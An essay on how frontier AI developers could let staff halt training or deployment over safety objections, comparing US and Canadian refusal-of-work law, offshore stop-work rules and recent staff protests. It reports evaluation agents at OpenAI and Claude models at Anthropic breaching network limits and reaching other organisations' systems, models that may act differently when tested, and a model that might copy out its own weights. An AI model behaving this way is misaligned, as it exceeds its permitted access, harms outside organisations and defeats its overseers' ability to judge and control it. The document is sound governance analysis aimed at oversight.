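# Halting AI Deployments When Staff Object on Safety Grounds: Stop-Work Procedures for Frontier Developers

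## What a halt procedure is, and the powers it is often confused with

A halt procedure is a set of written rules for what happens when someone inside an organisation says that work is too dangerous to continue. Offshore drilling has such rules, backed by law, and ordinary factories have weaker versions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), now face the same issue. If an employee believes that a model is not safe to train further, use inside the company or release to customers, somebody has to decide what happens to the work until the concern is resolved.

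An engineer who believes that a model due for release next week is unsafe can say so in a meeting, decline to do her share of the work, write to the board, call a regulator or quit. Before choosing, she would want to know what she can stop, for how long, and who decides next. The answers differ greatly between the powers that people describe as staff "halting" an AI system, and people often confuse these powers.

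A safety objection is a staff member's belief, stated with reasons, that a planned or current step could cause serious harm. A hold is a temporary stop on that step while other people examine the objection. A halt procedure specifies which objections lead to a hold, who examines them and what ends the hold.

### Where a halt can fall

To create a frontier model, a developer first adjusts a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) using a very large body of data. Further training shapes how the model behaves. Testers look for dangerous capabilities and failures of control, often starting well before training ends. The company's own staff then usually get to use the model (internal deployment), and later customers or the public do (release). "Deployment" on its own covers both.

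Some of the dangers that could justify a halt arise before a model is released. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a thief can steal the weights of a model that only staff use, its developers can misuse it, and a capable enough model could copy its own weights off the company's hardware before training is complete. She was writing about a hypothetical project under the US government, but none of these risks depends on who owns the computers.

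Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). A hold on release would not have prevented any of this. The paper also describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may already have made the release inevitable.

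A halt can apply to a training run, a test, internal use, a release, or a running service. A company has fewer options after release. It can switch off a service it hosts, which disrupts the customers who rely on it, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

Developers have some planned stopping points. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for safeguards, delay or a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints between stages, where the team must present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before moving on. She also wants emergency pauses that either technical staff or leadership can start. Frameworks and checkpoints mostly rely on conditions set in advance, which may not cover what the engineer has just seen.

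### After someone says stop

Labour law on dangerous work, particularly Canada's, offers a three-stage pattern. The employer investigates first. If that does not settle the matter, a legally required joint health and safety committee of workers and managers reviews it. If that also fails, a government inspector decides. In an AI laboratory, the equivalents would be an internal investigation with the step on hold, a review committee to judge whatever the investigation leaves unsettled, and an outside decision-maker, meaning a regulator, court or other body that the company does not control and that can order or lift a halt. At any point, someone with authority may override the objection, which means going ahead while it is unresolved. Much of the work in designing a halt procedure is deciding who may do this and who is told about it.

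Laboratories have said least about decisions to halt that are made outside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, third-party assessors who work inside a laboratory with access like that of an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. As of October 2026 they could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in this claim, but a single counterexample would refute it.

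### Six powers

| Power | What it stops | Who decides next | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one's own task | The refuser's part in the work | The employer, who may hand the task to someone else | While the danger lasts and no other remedy is in reach |
| Stopping the operation | Everyone's part in the work | The person in charge of the site | Until that person finds the danger gone |
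| Registering dissent | Nothing | Whoever was deciding already | The record stays; the work goes on |
| Holding a formal veto | One specified step | The holder of the veto | Until the holder agrees, or someone with the power to do so overrides |
| Whistleblowing | Nothing directly | A regulator, court or legislature, if it takes the matter up | No set time |
| Resigning | The objector's own work | The company, without her | For good |

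The right to refuse is a worker's legal right to decline a task that she reasonably believes is dangerous, without punishment. In the United States it is narrower than it sounds. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), about an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Maintenance workers there had to clear parts that fell from overhead conveyors onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several fell partly through the screen, one fell all the way and survived, and on June 28, 1974, another fell through and died. Two maintenance employees raised concerns with the maintenance superintendent on July 7 and with the plant safety director on July 9. The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands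 in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued, relying on a regulation of his department. Under the regulation, employees have no general right to walk off the job over unsafe conditions. The exception is for an employee who, with no reasonable alternative, refuses in good faith to expose himself to a dangerous condition. A reasonable person in his place would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury, and too little time to remove it through the normal enforcement channels. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to fix the problem and been unable to get it fixed. The Court upheld the regulation unanimously. The wording on FindLaw, current to January 2025, matches what the Court printed in 1980 apart from minor differences in abbreviation.

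The exception gives workers little power. Whirlpool had argued that the rule let employees shut down a plant, so the U.S. Supreme Court stressed the rule's limits in upholding it. Employees who rely on the rule cannot order the employer to correct the hazard, and they cannot clear other people out of the dangerous area. The employer may also discharge or reprimand them if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

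It is less clear whether employers must pay workers for the time they refuse to work. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), an official review of the Court's term, reports that they need not. The opinion does hold that the regulation itself doesn't require payment, but in a footnote the justices left open whether docking pay for those six hours was discrimination, and sent that question back to the trial court.

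The engineer faces a more basic obstacle, because the regulation protects workers who would otherwise be in danger themselves, and she would be safe at her desk. Some transport laws give broader protection, though not to AI engineers, according to *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace-safety agency. Seamen and drivers of commercial vehicles may refuse work if they reasonably fear serious injury to the public, and rail workers may refuse to authorise the use of equipment or track that presents an imminent hazard.

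Stop-work authority is the power of any worker to stop an operation, including other people's work. The US rules for offshore oil and gas contain an unusually clear version. Operators must give all personnel the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk, without fear of reprisal. The risk can be of death, serious physical harm, or significant harm to land, air or the marine environment, and the person who calls the stop need not be the one in danger. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The provision dates from 2013, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows June 2026 amendments to neighbouring sections but none to this one. Hurwitz, writing in the trade magazine *Offshore*, calls some form of this power one of the most pervasive features of offshore safety regimes around the world.

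After a stop, work may resume when the person on the facility with "ultimate work authority", whom the operator must identify in advance, determines that the imminent risk does not exist or no longer exists. That person must document the decision in writing as soon as practicable. This rule does not require the objector's agreement, a committee or any minimum delay, so a lawful stop could last five minutes.

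Toyota's andon cord applies the same idea to a car assembly line. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing Taiichi Ohno's book on the company's production system, describe a cord that any worker can pull to stop the whole factory, and a rule against punishing whoever pulls it. Both arrangements suit hazards that someone can inspect in person. If a supervisor can check a valve or a car door within minutes, there is little harm in letting someone so close to the work decide when to restart. Finding out whether a model is safe to release may take weeks, and safety would then depend much more on a rule that leaves the restart decision entirely to the person in charge.

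A formal veto belongs to a named person or post and applies to a named step. The standard example is the poll before a rocket launch, which Rosenbacke and colleagues take from Gene Kranz's memoir of Mission Control. Someone asks every station in turn, and any station can hold the rocket by saying "no-go", without having to persuade anyone. The launch cannot go ahead until every station has said yes, whereas under stop-work authority, drilling continues unless somebody speaks up. However, only the people in the poll have a veto, so a technician who spots a fault but isn't on the list has to reach someone who is.

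In an AI company, the person who must sign off on the safety tests before a release would naturally hold a veto. The strength of that veto depends on the rules for overriding it. If the chief executive can overrule the signer, or replace her just before the release, she has something closer to a right of dissent.

Registering dissent puts an objection on the record, which can be useful even though it stops nothing. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet gives a public opinion on bills before parliament votes. It cannot block a bill, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a government that goes ahead despite its objections does so publicly. Inside a company, the usual weakness is timing, because dissent logged after a decision could not have changed it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel to resolve disputes as well as record them, with a surrogate speaking for the dissenter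 so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. A channel that resolves disputes is something like a review committee.

A whistleblower takes a concern outside the chain of command, to a regulator, a legislature or the press, and the work continues until one of them acts. Deemer also tried something like this. He and Cornwell asked the safety director for the number of the local OSHA office (the director told them they "had better stop and think"), and Deemer spoke to an official about the screen that same day. The following night, they were ordered out onto the old screen. The Labor Department cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. A review commission affirmed the citation nearly five years after the accident, then gave the company six months to correct the condition. Even in an emergency, federal safety officials had to ask a court to close a plant, because Congress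 had considered letting them do it themselves in 1970 and declined. Whistleblower statutes, discussed later, mainly govern what the employer may do to the informant.

A resignation stops only the work of the person who resigns, and the developer loses someone who knew what to object to. Jacob Coxon still drew a great deal of attention to the risk when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

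Of these powers, only the stop and the veto would change the engineer's release date. Neither includes much of a process for what happens next, so the staged procedure adds one. Like a stop, it takes effect immediately, but it only holds the release while people other than the objector and the team that wants to release decide whether to go ahead.

### The refusal that changes nothing

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is unsafe and refuses to run the last test in its release plan. Her manager gives the test to a colleague, the model passes, and the release goes ahead on schedule.

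The researcher declined to do the work herself, which is all the right in *Whirlpool* covers, but nobody halted it, and the company lost perhaps an afternoon. The company may even have ended up worse informed, because the person with the doubts was probably the one best placed to say what the test should look for, and the colleague may never have heard why she declined. If the company wants the refusal to count as a safety objection, it has to put the task itself on hold, so that nobody else may take it up until someone has answered her reasons.

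Small changes to the facts change which power is at issue. If she thinks the test itself is dangerous, as the evaluations at OpenAI turned out to be for Hugging Face, it is dangerous whoever runs it, and she needs stop-work authority over the test. If she is the only person who can run it and the release requires a result, her refusal happens to work as a veto, but only until the company trains a replacement or drops the test from the plan.

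If all of an employee's colleagues also refuse a task, nobody is left to do it. This is collective action, which is covered by separate law. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Whirlpool* that American employees already had a protected right to strike over safety issues. But collective action depends on numbers, and a halt procedure has to work even when the person who is right is the only one objecting.

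### The objection to what a system is for

In February 2026 the US Defense Department cut off Anthropic, which had asked for a contract clause to keep its technology out of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Staff at rival companies then called for similar limits. More than 100 Google AI employees made the request to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed an open letter, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. On April 27 more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared AI "being used in inhumane or extremely harmful ways", according to a Washington Post report reprinted as News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified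 AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports that more than 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents.

Google signed a deal anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes how he fought it from inside the company and then left. A Google director resigned in June over the new Pentagon contracts, according to Collins in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she left over the company's current military contracts, and expressly not over "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

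One way to judge whether letters like these should trigger a hold is to ask whether the objection would remain if the system worked perfectly. If Google could prove that its model always did exactly what Google and the Pentagon intended, most of the basis for calling the model unsafe would disappear. The core objection in the April letter would remain because it is a moral objection to the use. Someone who opposes mass surveillance would still object to a surveillance system that never makes an error, and may well object to it more.

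The line is less clean than this suggests, because a safety objection by definition concerns serious harm, and a weapon does serious harm when it works. Read literally, the definition covers everything in the letter. A halt procedure probably needs a narrower reading that covers only harm the developer does not mean to permit, whether the model fails, somebody misuses it or people lose control of it. That reading includes helping a terrorist with a pathogen, which no developer sets out to allow, but not a use the company has knowingly agreed to in a contract, where the dispute is over what to allow.

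Parts of the April letter are safety claims even on the narrow reading. The signers wrote that AI systems "do make mistakes", and they warned that on classified work harmful uses could happen without Google knowing or being able to stop them. An investigator can examine how often the model errs on the kind of task in the contract and what monitoring the company would give up. An employee who raised those points separately, with evidence, would have as good a claim to a hold as the engineer with her release.

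Objections on other grounds are kept out of the halt procedure mostly because of who would decide them. People who understand model testing have some standing to judge whether the results support a release, but neither they nor an AI safety regulator would have any special standing to judge whether a company should work for its country's military. Moral objections are no less serious, but staff have to pursue them through petitions, collective pressure and resignation, which have a mixed record. According to Financial Express, staff protest in 2018 forced Google to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone targets, but the 2026 letter did not stop the new deal.

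Managers and employees can also both abuse this distinction. A manager who wants to dismiss an inconvenient safety objection can call it political, and an employee who opposes a contract on principle can claim to be worried about error rates. Asking what would remain of the objection if the system worked perfectly should catch a fair number of both cases, provided someone outside the release team asks.

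## How labour law handles a refusal of dangerous work

Under sections 128 and 129 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), a worker who refuses a dangerous task starts a procedure that can go from her supervisor up to a federal official. The procedure covers airlines, banks, pipelines, telecommunications companies and other federally regulated employers, which together have a little over a million workers. Much of its present form comes from amendments that took effect in October 2014.

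### From the refusal to the federal decision

Under Canadian federal labour law, an airport baggage handler who thinks the brakes on a loading vehicle are failing may refuse to drive it if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is a danger to her or another employee. *Right to refuse dangerous work*, a guide from the Government of Canada's Labour Program, which enforces these rules, gives the legal definition of danger. Roughly, a danger is a hazard that could reasonably be expected to pose an imminent or serious threat to someone's life or health before the hazard can be corrected.

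She has to tell her employer without delay. The employer must then investigate immediately, with her present, and write up the results. If it agrees that the vehicle is dangerous, it must act at once to protect employees and tell the joint health and safety committee what it did.

If the employer disagrees and the worker isn't persuaded, she can go on refusing, and she reports this to the employer and the committee. The committee picks two of its members to investigate, one representing workers and one representing management. They start immediately, work in her presence, and give the employer a written report with any recommendations. The employer can send more information and ask them to reconsider, but the investigators don't have to change their report.

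The employer then decides whether there is a danger and, if there is, whether the Code permits this refusal. Even if both committee members think the brakes are failing, they can't keep the vehicle off the tarmac if management disagrees. But they can put their view in a report, and if the handler still refuses, the employer must immediately inform the federal government and send it copies of the reports, including theirs.

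The file goes to the Labour Program's Head of Compliance and Enforcement (the Head). The Head must investigate unless another legal procedure suits the matter better, the refusal is trivial, frivolous or vexatious, or the worker is acting in bad faith. If the Head declines to investigate on one of those grounds, the handler loses the right to keep refusing and has 30 days to ask the Federal Court to review that decision. If the Head investigates, the handler may keep refusing until the Head issues a decision.

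If the Head finds a danger, they must issue directions to the employer. In March 2020, for example, federal officials found that COVID-19 put Air Canada flight attendants in danger. They ordered the airline "to alter the activity that constitutes the danger immediately", according to Global News' *Feds investigated some coronavirus dangers on airplanes without speaking to airline workers* (2020). Workers may continue to refuse until the employer complies or an appeal changes or cancels the directions. The employer, an employee or a union has 30 days to appeal.

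A finding of no danger ends the refusal. The handler has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a labour tribunal, but she can't refuse to drive while she waits for its decision. The rules therefore favour the worker until someone outside the company has decided, and then favour the employer.

| Step | Who is present | Time limit | May someone else do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
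| Employer's investigation | The refuser | Immediate start; written report immediately afterwards | No |
| Committee's investigation | The refuser, one worker member and one management member | Immediate start; written report immediately afterwards | No |
| Employer's decision | Nobody else need be | None stated | No |
| Head's investigation | At the Head's discretion: the employer, the refuser and one worker representative | None for the decision; written notice immediately afterwards | Yes, on conditions |

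The Code sets no time limit in hours or days for the steps before an appeal. This worried Walter Manning of Unifor, a large private-sector union, when Parliament was considering the 2014 amendments. He told senators that disputes used to reach a safety officer within minutes or hours, and that the new written reports could stretch this to days. According to the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology* (2013), he said an employer acting in bad faith could prolong a dispute "almost indefinitely". John Beckett, speaking for FETCO, an association of federally regulated employers, replied that everyone has a reason to hurry when machinery is idle.

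The federal process can also be slow. On March 3, 2023, an Elections Canada employee refused to work, and the Head took until November 1 to rule that the refusal was frivolous and needed no further investigation. The Federal Court upheld that ruling. OHS Insider (2025), a trade publication, describes what seems to be the same case as a refusal over COVID-19 in which the workplace committee had sided with the agency. The court ordered the employee to pay $2,000 in legal costs.

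### Pay, and who does the job in the meantime

The Canada Labour Code treats people who refuse dangerous work more generously than Whirlpool did. If a refusal stops work, all affected employees, including those not involved in the dispute, are paid as if they were working until the job resumes or the shift ends. Employees on the next shift are also paid unless the employer gives them at least an hour's notice not to come in. The employer may assign any of these employees reasonable alternative work. It can reclaim the pay only from someone who knew the refusal was unjustified, and only after that person has exhausted every appeal. A union contract can change these terms. According to the National Joint Council's training text *Module 8*, federal civil servants who refuse dangerous work receive wages and benefits throughout the process.

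The rule on replacements matters more for a halt procedure. Under the Labour Program's guide, employers cannot give the refused task to someone else until the internal investigations are complete and the case has gone to the federal government. After that they can, if the replacement is qualified, knows about the refusal and the reasons for it, and will not be in danger.

However, sections 128 and 129 state these conditions only for the period of the Head's investigation. They do not spell out the earlier ban on reassigning the work, and Manning told senators that the amendments would let employers reassign it before the case reached the government. The guide and the National Joint Council both treat the ban as settled, so it probably applies in practice. Anyone copying the procedure would do well to state the ban explicitly.

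Even under the guide's interpretation, the Code stops the task only during the internal stages. Once the case goes to the government, the employer can have a willing and informed substitute do the dangerous job before anyone from outside has inspected the hazard.

### Two refusals the Code does not permit

A worker may not refuse dangerous work if refusing would directly endanger someone else's life, health or safety. An air traffic controller who sees water dripping onto live wiring has a good reason to leave her desk, but she may not leave while planes are on approach and nobody can take over. A stricter rule applies on ships and aircraft in operation. The employee reports the danger to the person in charge, who decides whether she may stop, and she must accept that decision until the ship docks or the plane completes its flight.

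A worker cannot refuse work over a danger that is a normal condition of employment. A prison guard can't refuse a shift because inmates are sometimes violent, though he would have a better case if half the usual staff were missing.

It can be hard to say what is normal. *Hazard or Hardship* (Hilgert, 2013), a history and critique of the right to refuse, describes how Quebec arrived at a similar test under its provincial law. In the early 1980s, Quebec's inspectors accepted refusals that depended on the worker's own condition, including those of an electrician allergic to insulation and a teacher with a bad back who would not regularly lift disabled pupils. After courts ruled out personal conditions, the inspectors began to ask whether the working conditions were abnormal for the industry.

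Under that test, the more routinely dangerous an industry is, the less its workers can refuse. But without an exception like this, the guard could refuse every shift on the same ground.

### Ontario's shorter route and the Nordic stop

Most Canadian workers come under provincial law instead. Ontario handles a refusal in two stages. The employer investigates first, with the worker and a worker representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job unsafe, either side can call the Ministry of Labour. An inspector then investigates with the worker, a safety representative and a manager present, and gives them all a written decision, according to *Work Refusal* (2014), a flow chart from IUOE Local 793, a union of heavy-equipment operators.

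In Ontario, someone representing the workers observes the employer's investigation as it happens, and there is no separate committee investigation. Under the federal Code, the committee investigates after management has put its position in writing. Ontario's procedure is quicker, and managers may also find it harder to dismiss a concern in front of a witness. *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada*, from the national workplace-safety centre, CCOHS, explains that while waiting for the inspector, the employer can offer the job to another worker, who must be told about the refusal and the reasons for it.

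Norway and Sweden go further by allowing a safety representative, whom the employees elect or their union appoints, to stop the work for everyone. The representative may do this only if they believe there is an immediate danger to life or health that nothing else will avert in time. The work stays stopped until the labour inspectorate rules, and the representative is not liable for the employer's losses.

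A Canadian employer can bring in a substitute once the case has been referred to the government, while a Norwegian employer has to wait for the inspector and so has a reason to want the inspector there quickly. The Nordic rule also means a junior employee doesn't have to defy her own manager, because a colleague whose role includes stopping work can stop the work for her. She does have to convince that colleague, and if she can't, the work continues.

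### Who sits on the committee

Under the federal Code, managers may not outnumber workers on a joint committee. Beckett told the Senate of Canada that workers usually have a majority. He said the committees he had served on had two or three managers and six to ten employees. If there is a union, it chooses the worker members. One senator worried that they had no qualifications in engineering or medicine. Manning and Beckett disagreed on most other points that morning, but both answered that the members know the work better than anyone.

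The number of committee members on each side matters less in a refusal, because only two members investigate, one from each side. If they disagree, sections 128 and 129 provide no way to break the tie. Neither can speak for the committee alone, so management can't tell the government that the committee found no danger unless the worker member agreed. If management chose both investigators, or had a majority that could outvote the worker, the committee's report would add little to the employer's own.

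The Labour Program's guide also recommends, but does not require, that the management investigator be someone other than the person who carried out the employer's original investigation. This seems too weak, because someone who has just signed a report finding no danger would be reviewing their own work.

### How often inspectors agree with the worker

The often-cited figure that 80% of Canadian work refusals end in a finding of no danger came from the government, though an MP repeated it in a 2013 debate. Labour Program officials told a parliamentary committee that more than 80% of refusals over the previous ten years had ended in no-danger decisions, even after appeals (House of Commons, *HUMA Committee Meeting*, 2013). *Notice to employers under federal jurisdiction* (2014), by the law firm Lavery, quotes a government paper that gives the ten years as 2003–2013.

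The officials counted 150 to 200 cases a year, some involving groups of workers. One MP's research had found fewer than 1,000 in the decade. The Code covered about 1.25 million workers at the time, so even 200 cases a year was about one for every 6,000 workers.

Few people appeal a no-danger decision. In the year to March 2025, the labour tribunal received seven appeals against such decisions and 18 against directions, according to the Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). Of the 143 health and safety matters it received, 115 were complaints of reprisal. Those complaints can involve other safety rights as well as refusals, but disputes over punishment still seem far more common at the tribunal than disputes over whether the danger was real.

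During COVID-19, inspectors upheld even fewer refusals. According to Global News, the federal government had received at least 47 refusals over the virus by June 2020. It found danger in three, all involving flight attendants, and no danger in 41. It ruled two inadmissible and attributed one to normal conditions of employment. In Ontario, inspectors upheld one refusal out of 280 between January and June, according to Mondaq's *Pushing the limits on work refusal rights*. The law-firm article *Majority of Canadians’ Work Refusal Claims Being Denied Amid COVID-19* reports 27 refusals in Newfoundland and Labrador, all in health care, and says investigators found no real danger.

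Some of the federal investigations look poor. The flight attendants' union knew of at least ten cases in which an investigator found no danger without interviewing the worker who had refused. The Code may have allowed this, because it requires the employer and the committee to investigate in the worker's presence unless the worker stays away, but the Head only "may" do so. According to the union, one airline worker refused on March 21 and received a no-danger decision on March 29. The report behind the decision came on April 17, after the ten days for an appeal had run out, but the worker appealed anyway. Between the decision and the report, a Transport Canada official had asked the worker to "cease and desist" from contacting his staff.

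### Who refuses

Unionised workers make most of the recorded refusals. Hilgert collects three studies from the 1980s and early 1990s. Robert Hebdon looked at 297 refusals that Ontario inspectors investigated in 1987–88 and found that unionised workers made 83.8% of them. Eric Tucker found a figure of 91% for 139 Ontario refusals a few years earlier. In Quebec, Marc Renaud and Chantal St-Jacques examined about 1,200 cases from 1981 to 1985. Non-union employees were 72.2% of the province's workforce but made only 2.9% of the refusals, so union members made more than 80 times as many refusals per head.

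Some of this gap probably reflects the kinds of work involved, since mines and heavy industry have both more hazards and more unions than offices do, but this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 80. Tucker concluded that workers who do not already have some power will not use the right. Another possibility is that non-union workers do refuse but give up, or win, before an inspector hears about it.

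Workers can find it hard to refuse dangerous work even when they have a union. Garry Gray spent five months working in a large unionised factory that had a full-time safety representative and claimed to put safety first. He found that workers avoided refusing because it meant a confrontation. They also disagreed about what was dangerous. Gray thought it dangerous to climb a stack of pipes fifteen feet high on the back of a truck, while a colleague who used to be a miner thought it was "not that bad".

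Mark Harcourt studied tribunal cases about workers disciplined for refusing work they considered dangerous. Workers had to meet several rigid conditions to be protected, but the tribunals did not ask managers to justify their right to manage. The tribunals also spent a lot of time on insubordination, length of service and work records, which are irrelevant to whether the job was safe.

### Is the right too narrow?

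Hilgert thinks the laws on refusing dangerous work are flawed in their design. Canada, the United States and Convention No. 155, an international labour treaty from 1981, all protect a refusal only if the hazard passes some threshold, and someone other than the worker judges whether it does. He points out that the worker may have to defend a claim about risk that even an epidemiologist would find difficult, usually without a lawyer. The law also treats each worker's refusal as a separate case, even when a whole crew walks off together. Hilgert prefers a doctrine that the US labour board once used, which protected even a lone employee who protested in good faith about a shared safety concern, whether or not the complaint was correct.

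To see how the threshold works in practice, he obtained 326 US case files from 2004 to 2008 in which workers claimed that their employers had retaliated against them for refusing. Investigators dismissed 66.3% of the claims, and 21.3% ended in settlements. In the 241 files that recorded the employer's defence, only 8.3% of employers mainly argued that the workplace was safe. The others mostly said that the worker had been insubordinate, had abandoned the job or had quit. One employer took down the disputed scaffolding before the inspector arrived, and another filled in the trench.

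These files are better evidence about American law than about Canadian law. An American worker complains after losing pay or a job, and has to prove the case. In Canada, an inspector can come during the refusal, and an employer who disciplines the worker for refusing has to prove that the discipline was proper. The Canadian studies Hilgert relies on came before the 2014 procedure, and most are decades old.

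At the 2013 hearings, officials and employers defended the narrow right to refuse on practical grounds, though they were not responding to Hilgert. The Labour Program had about 80 safety officers for the whole country, who sometimes travelled to refusals in the middle of the night. Officials said officers would prevent more injuries by spending those hours inspecting high-risk workplaces. They added that disabling injuries in federally regulated industries had fallen by about 22% between 2007 and 2011. They did not show that inspections caused the fall, and Manning pointed out that deaths at work across Canada had stayed at over 900 a year. Still, inspectors' time is scarce, and each refusal uses some of it.

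Hilgert's alternative is also incomplete. Protecting every good-faith objector settles whether the employer may punish the baggage handler, but somebody still has to decide whether the vehicle goes back into service, and that decision has to depend on the state of the brakes. It may well be best to use both rules, with a generous test for protecting the person and a stricter one for keeping the work stopped.

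### What the 80% means

Beckett called the 80% "sobering" and took it to show that many refusals are unwarranted. An official was more careful, telling MPs that the refusals "weren't deemed illegitimate" (openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary debates). A no-danger decision means that the hazard did not meet the legal definition, not that the worker was lying or even careless.

There is little direct evidence of misuse. The Code allows the Head to dismiss frivolous and bad-faith refusals, so large-scale misuse should show up in those dismissals. Officials ruled two of the 47 federal COVID-19 cases inadmissible, which is about 4% even if both were frivolous. Beckett said that in his 25 years as a safety professional he had seen more frivolous refusals under federal law than under provincial law, but he had no count. Manning countered that his 2,000 members at the railway CP had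 taken two refusals through the procedure that year and both had ended in orders to stop the dangerous activity, though two cases chosen by a union are also weak evidence.

A strict legal test explains more, particularly during the pandemic. A worker had to point to something specific about the job, not just a general fear of infection. A finding of "no danger" clearly did not mean there was no risk. The flight attendants' union estimated that more than 60 of its members caught the virus in the early weeks, though some may have caught it outside work, and they may not have been the people who refused.

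Strictness less obviously explains the earlier decade, because the written definition of danger was broader before 2014 and expressly included potential hazards and exposures likely to cause chronic illness. Officials said the new wording only matched how decision-makers had already been reading the old definition. If so, the test was stricter in practice than workers reading the Code would have expected.

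The other large factor is which refusals reach an inspector. Beckett guessed that supervisors settle about 99% of refusals on the spot, by fixing a light or a seat belt, and that nobody records these. If he is right, then out of 1,000 refusals, supervisors settle 990 and ten reach an inspector, who finds danger in two. Someone who saw only the inspector's files would conclude that workers are wrong four times out of five, even though supervisors had agreed with nearly all of them. The files would be misleading even if the true figure were somewhat different from 99%. A laboratory that adopted this kind of procedure should expect the same problem, since its review committee would mostly see objections that managers had already rejected.

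So the 80% is probably due mostly to the selection of cases and the strictness of the test, with misuse playing a smaller part that nobody has measured. Better records would help, because when MPs asked in how many of the no-danger cases the safety officer had still told the employer to correct something, officials said they could not link the two in their data. The 80% therefore includes any case where a worker refuses to use a machine and the officer finds no danger but has the employer replace a worn guard.

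## Where an AI laboratory differs from an ordinary workplace

Canada's procedure is worth copying in an AI laboratory if four premises hold there:

1. The people closest to the work tend to see danger first.
2. They lack the power or the incentive to act on what they see.
3. A short stop costs little compared with the harm it may prevent.
4. Somebody competent can judge whether the danger is real.

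All four premises hold fairly well for the baggage handler. She can feel the brakes failing, her supervisor can punish her for complaining, a stop delays the airport by about an hour, and a mechanic can settle the argument by looking at the vehicle. Each premise holds somewhat less well in an AI laboratory.

### Who notices first

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence that staff see danger first. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

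Anthropic's staff seem to have noticed even less. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The handler can feel her brakes failing, but a dangerous model may leave only a few odd lines in a very long log, and it may also behave well when people are watching. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned around the start of October 2026, warned that the latest models may recognise a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend) and change their behaviour to suit it.

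The premise still holds in a weaker form, because staff only need to see more than anyone else who could act in time. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own servers only after the attack had started. Regulators and the public see even less, because the logs and test results are company secrets that staff cannot easily pass on. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

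Somebody at OpenAI already had part of the evidence in May. If an unexplained burst of traffic had been enough to require a written answer, the audit might have come earlier, though this is a guess. Labour law expects a worker to identify the hazard, such as faulty brakes, but this possibility suggests that a laboratory should accept objections from people who can't yet say what the hazard is.

### Power and pay

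Frontier researchers appear to have some power over their employers because they are scarce and a rival would quickly hire many of them. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

But staff can use the same power to prevent a halt. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay written after that revolt, considers what would happen if a laboratory stopped frontier work because a danger threshold had been crossed. This would most affect the staff who make models more capable, who tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company. They could rally their colleagues against the decision or take their knowledge to a competitor that hadn't stopped. A company that expects this has a reason never to pause.

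The author admits to knowing almost nothing about how laboratories are governed internally, and the argument concerns a company-wide pause, which is far more disruptive than a hold on one release. But the point about incentives also applies to smaller stops because of how laboratories pay staff. A reader replying to the essay noted that part of this pay is a share in future profits, which would be worth much less if work on capabilities stopped.

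If an engineer has shares worth $2 million on paper, and her safety objection delays next week's release and lowers the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, as would every colleague with the same holding. Canada's rule protecting wages during a refusal would not cover this loss. Such losses matter most when a company is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in the autumn of 2026.

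An employee who holds equity in the laboratory would lose money if its model caused a catastrophe, so her shares give her some reason to object. That reason is weak because a delay would almost certainly lose her money right away, while a catastrophe is unlikely and would mostly harm other people.

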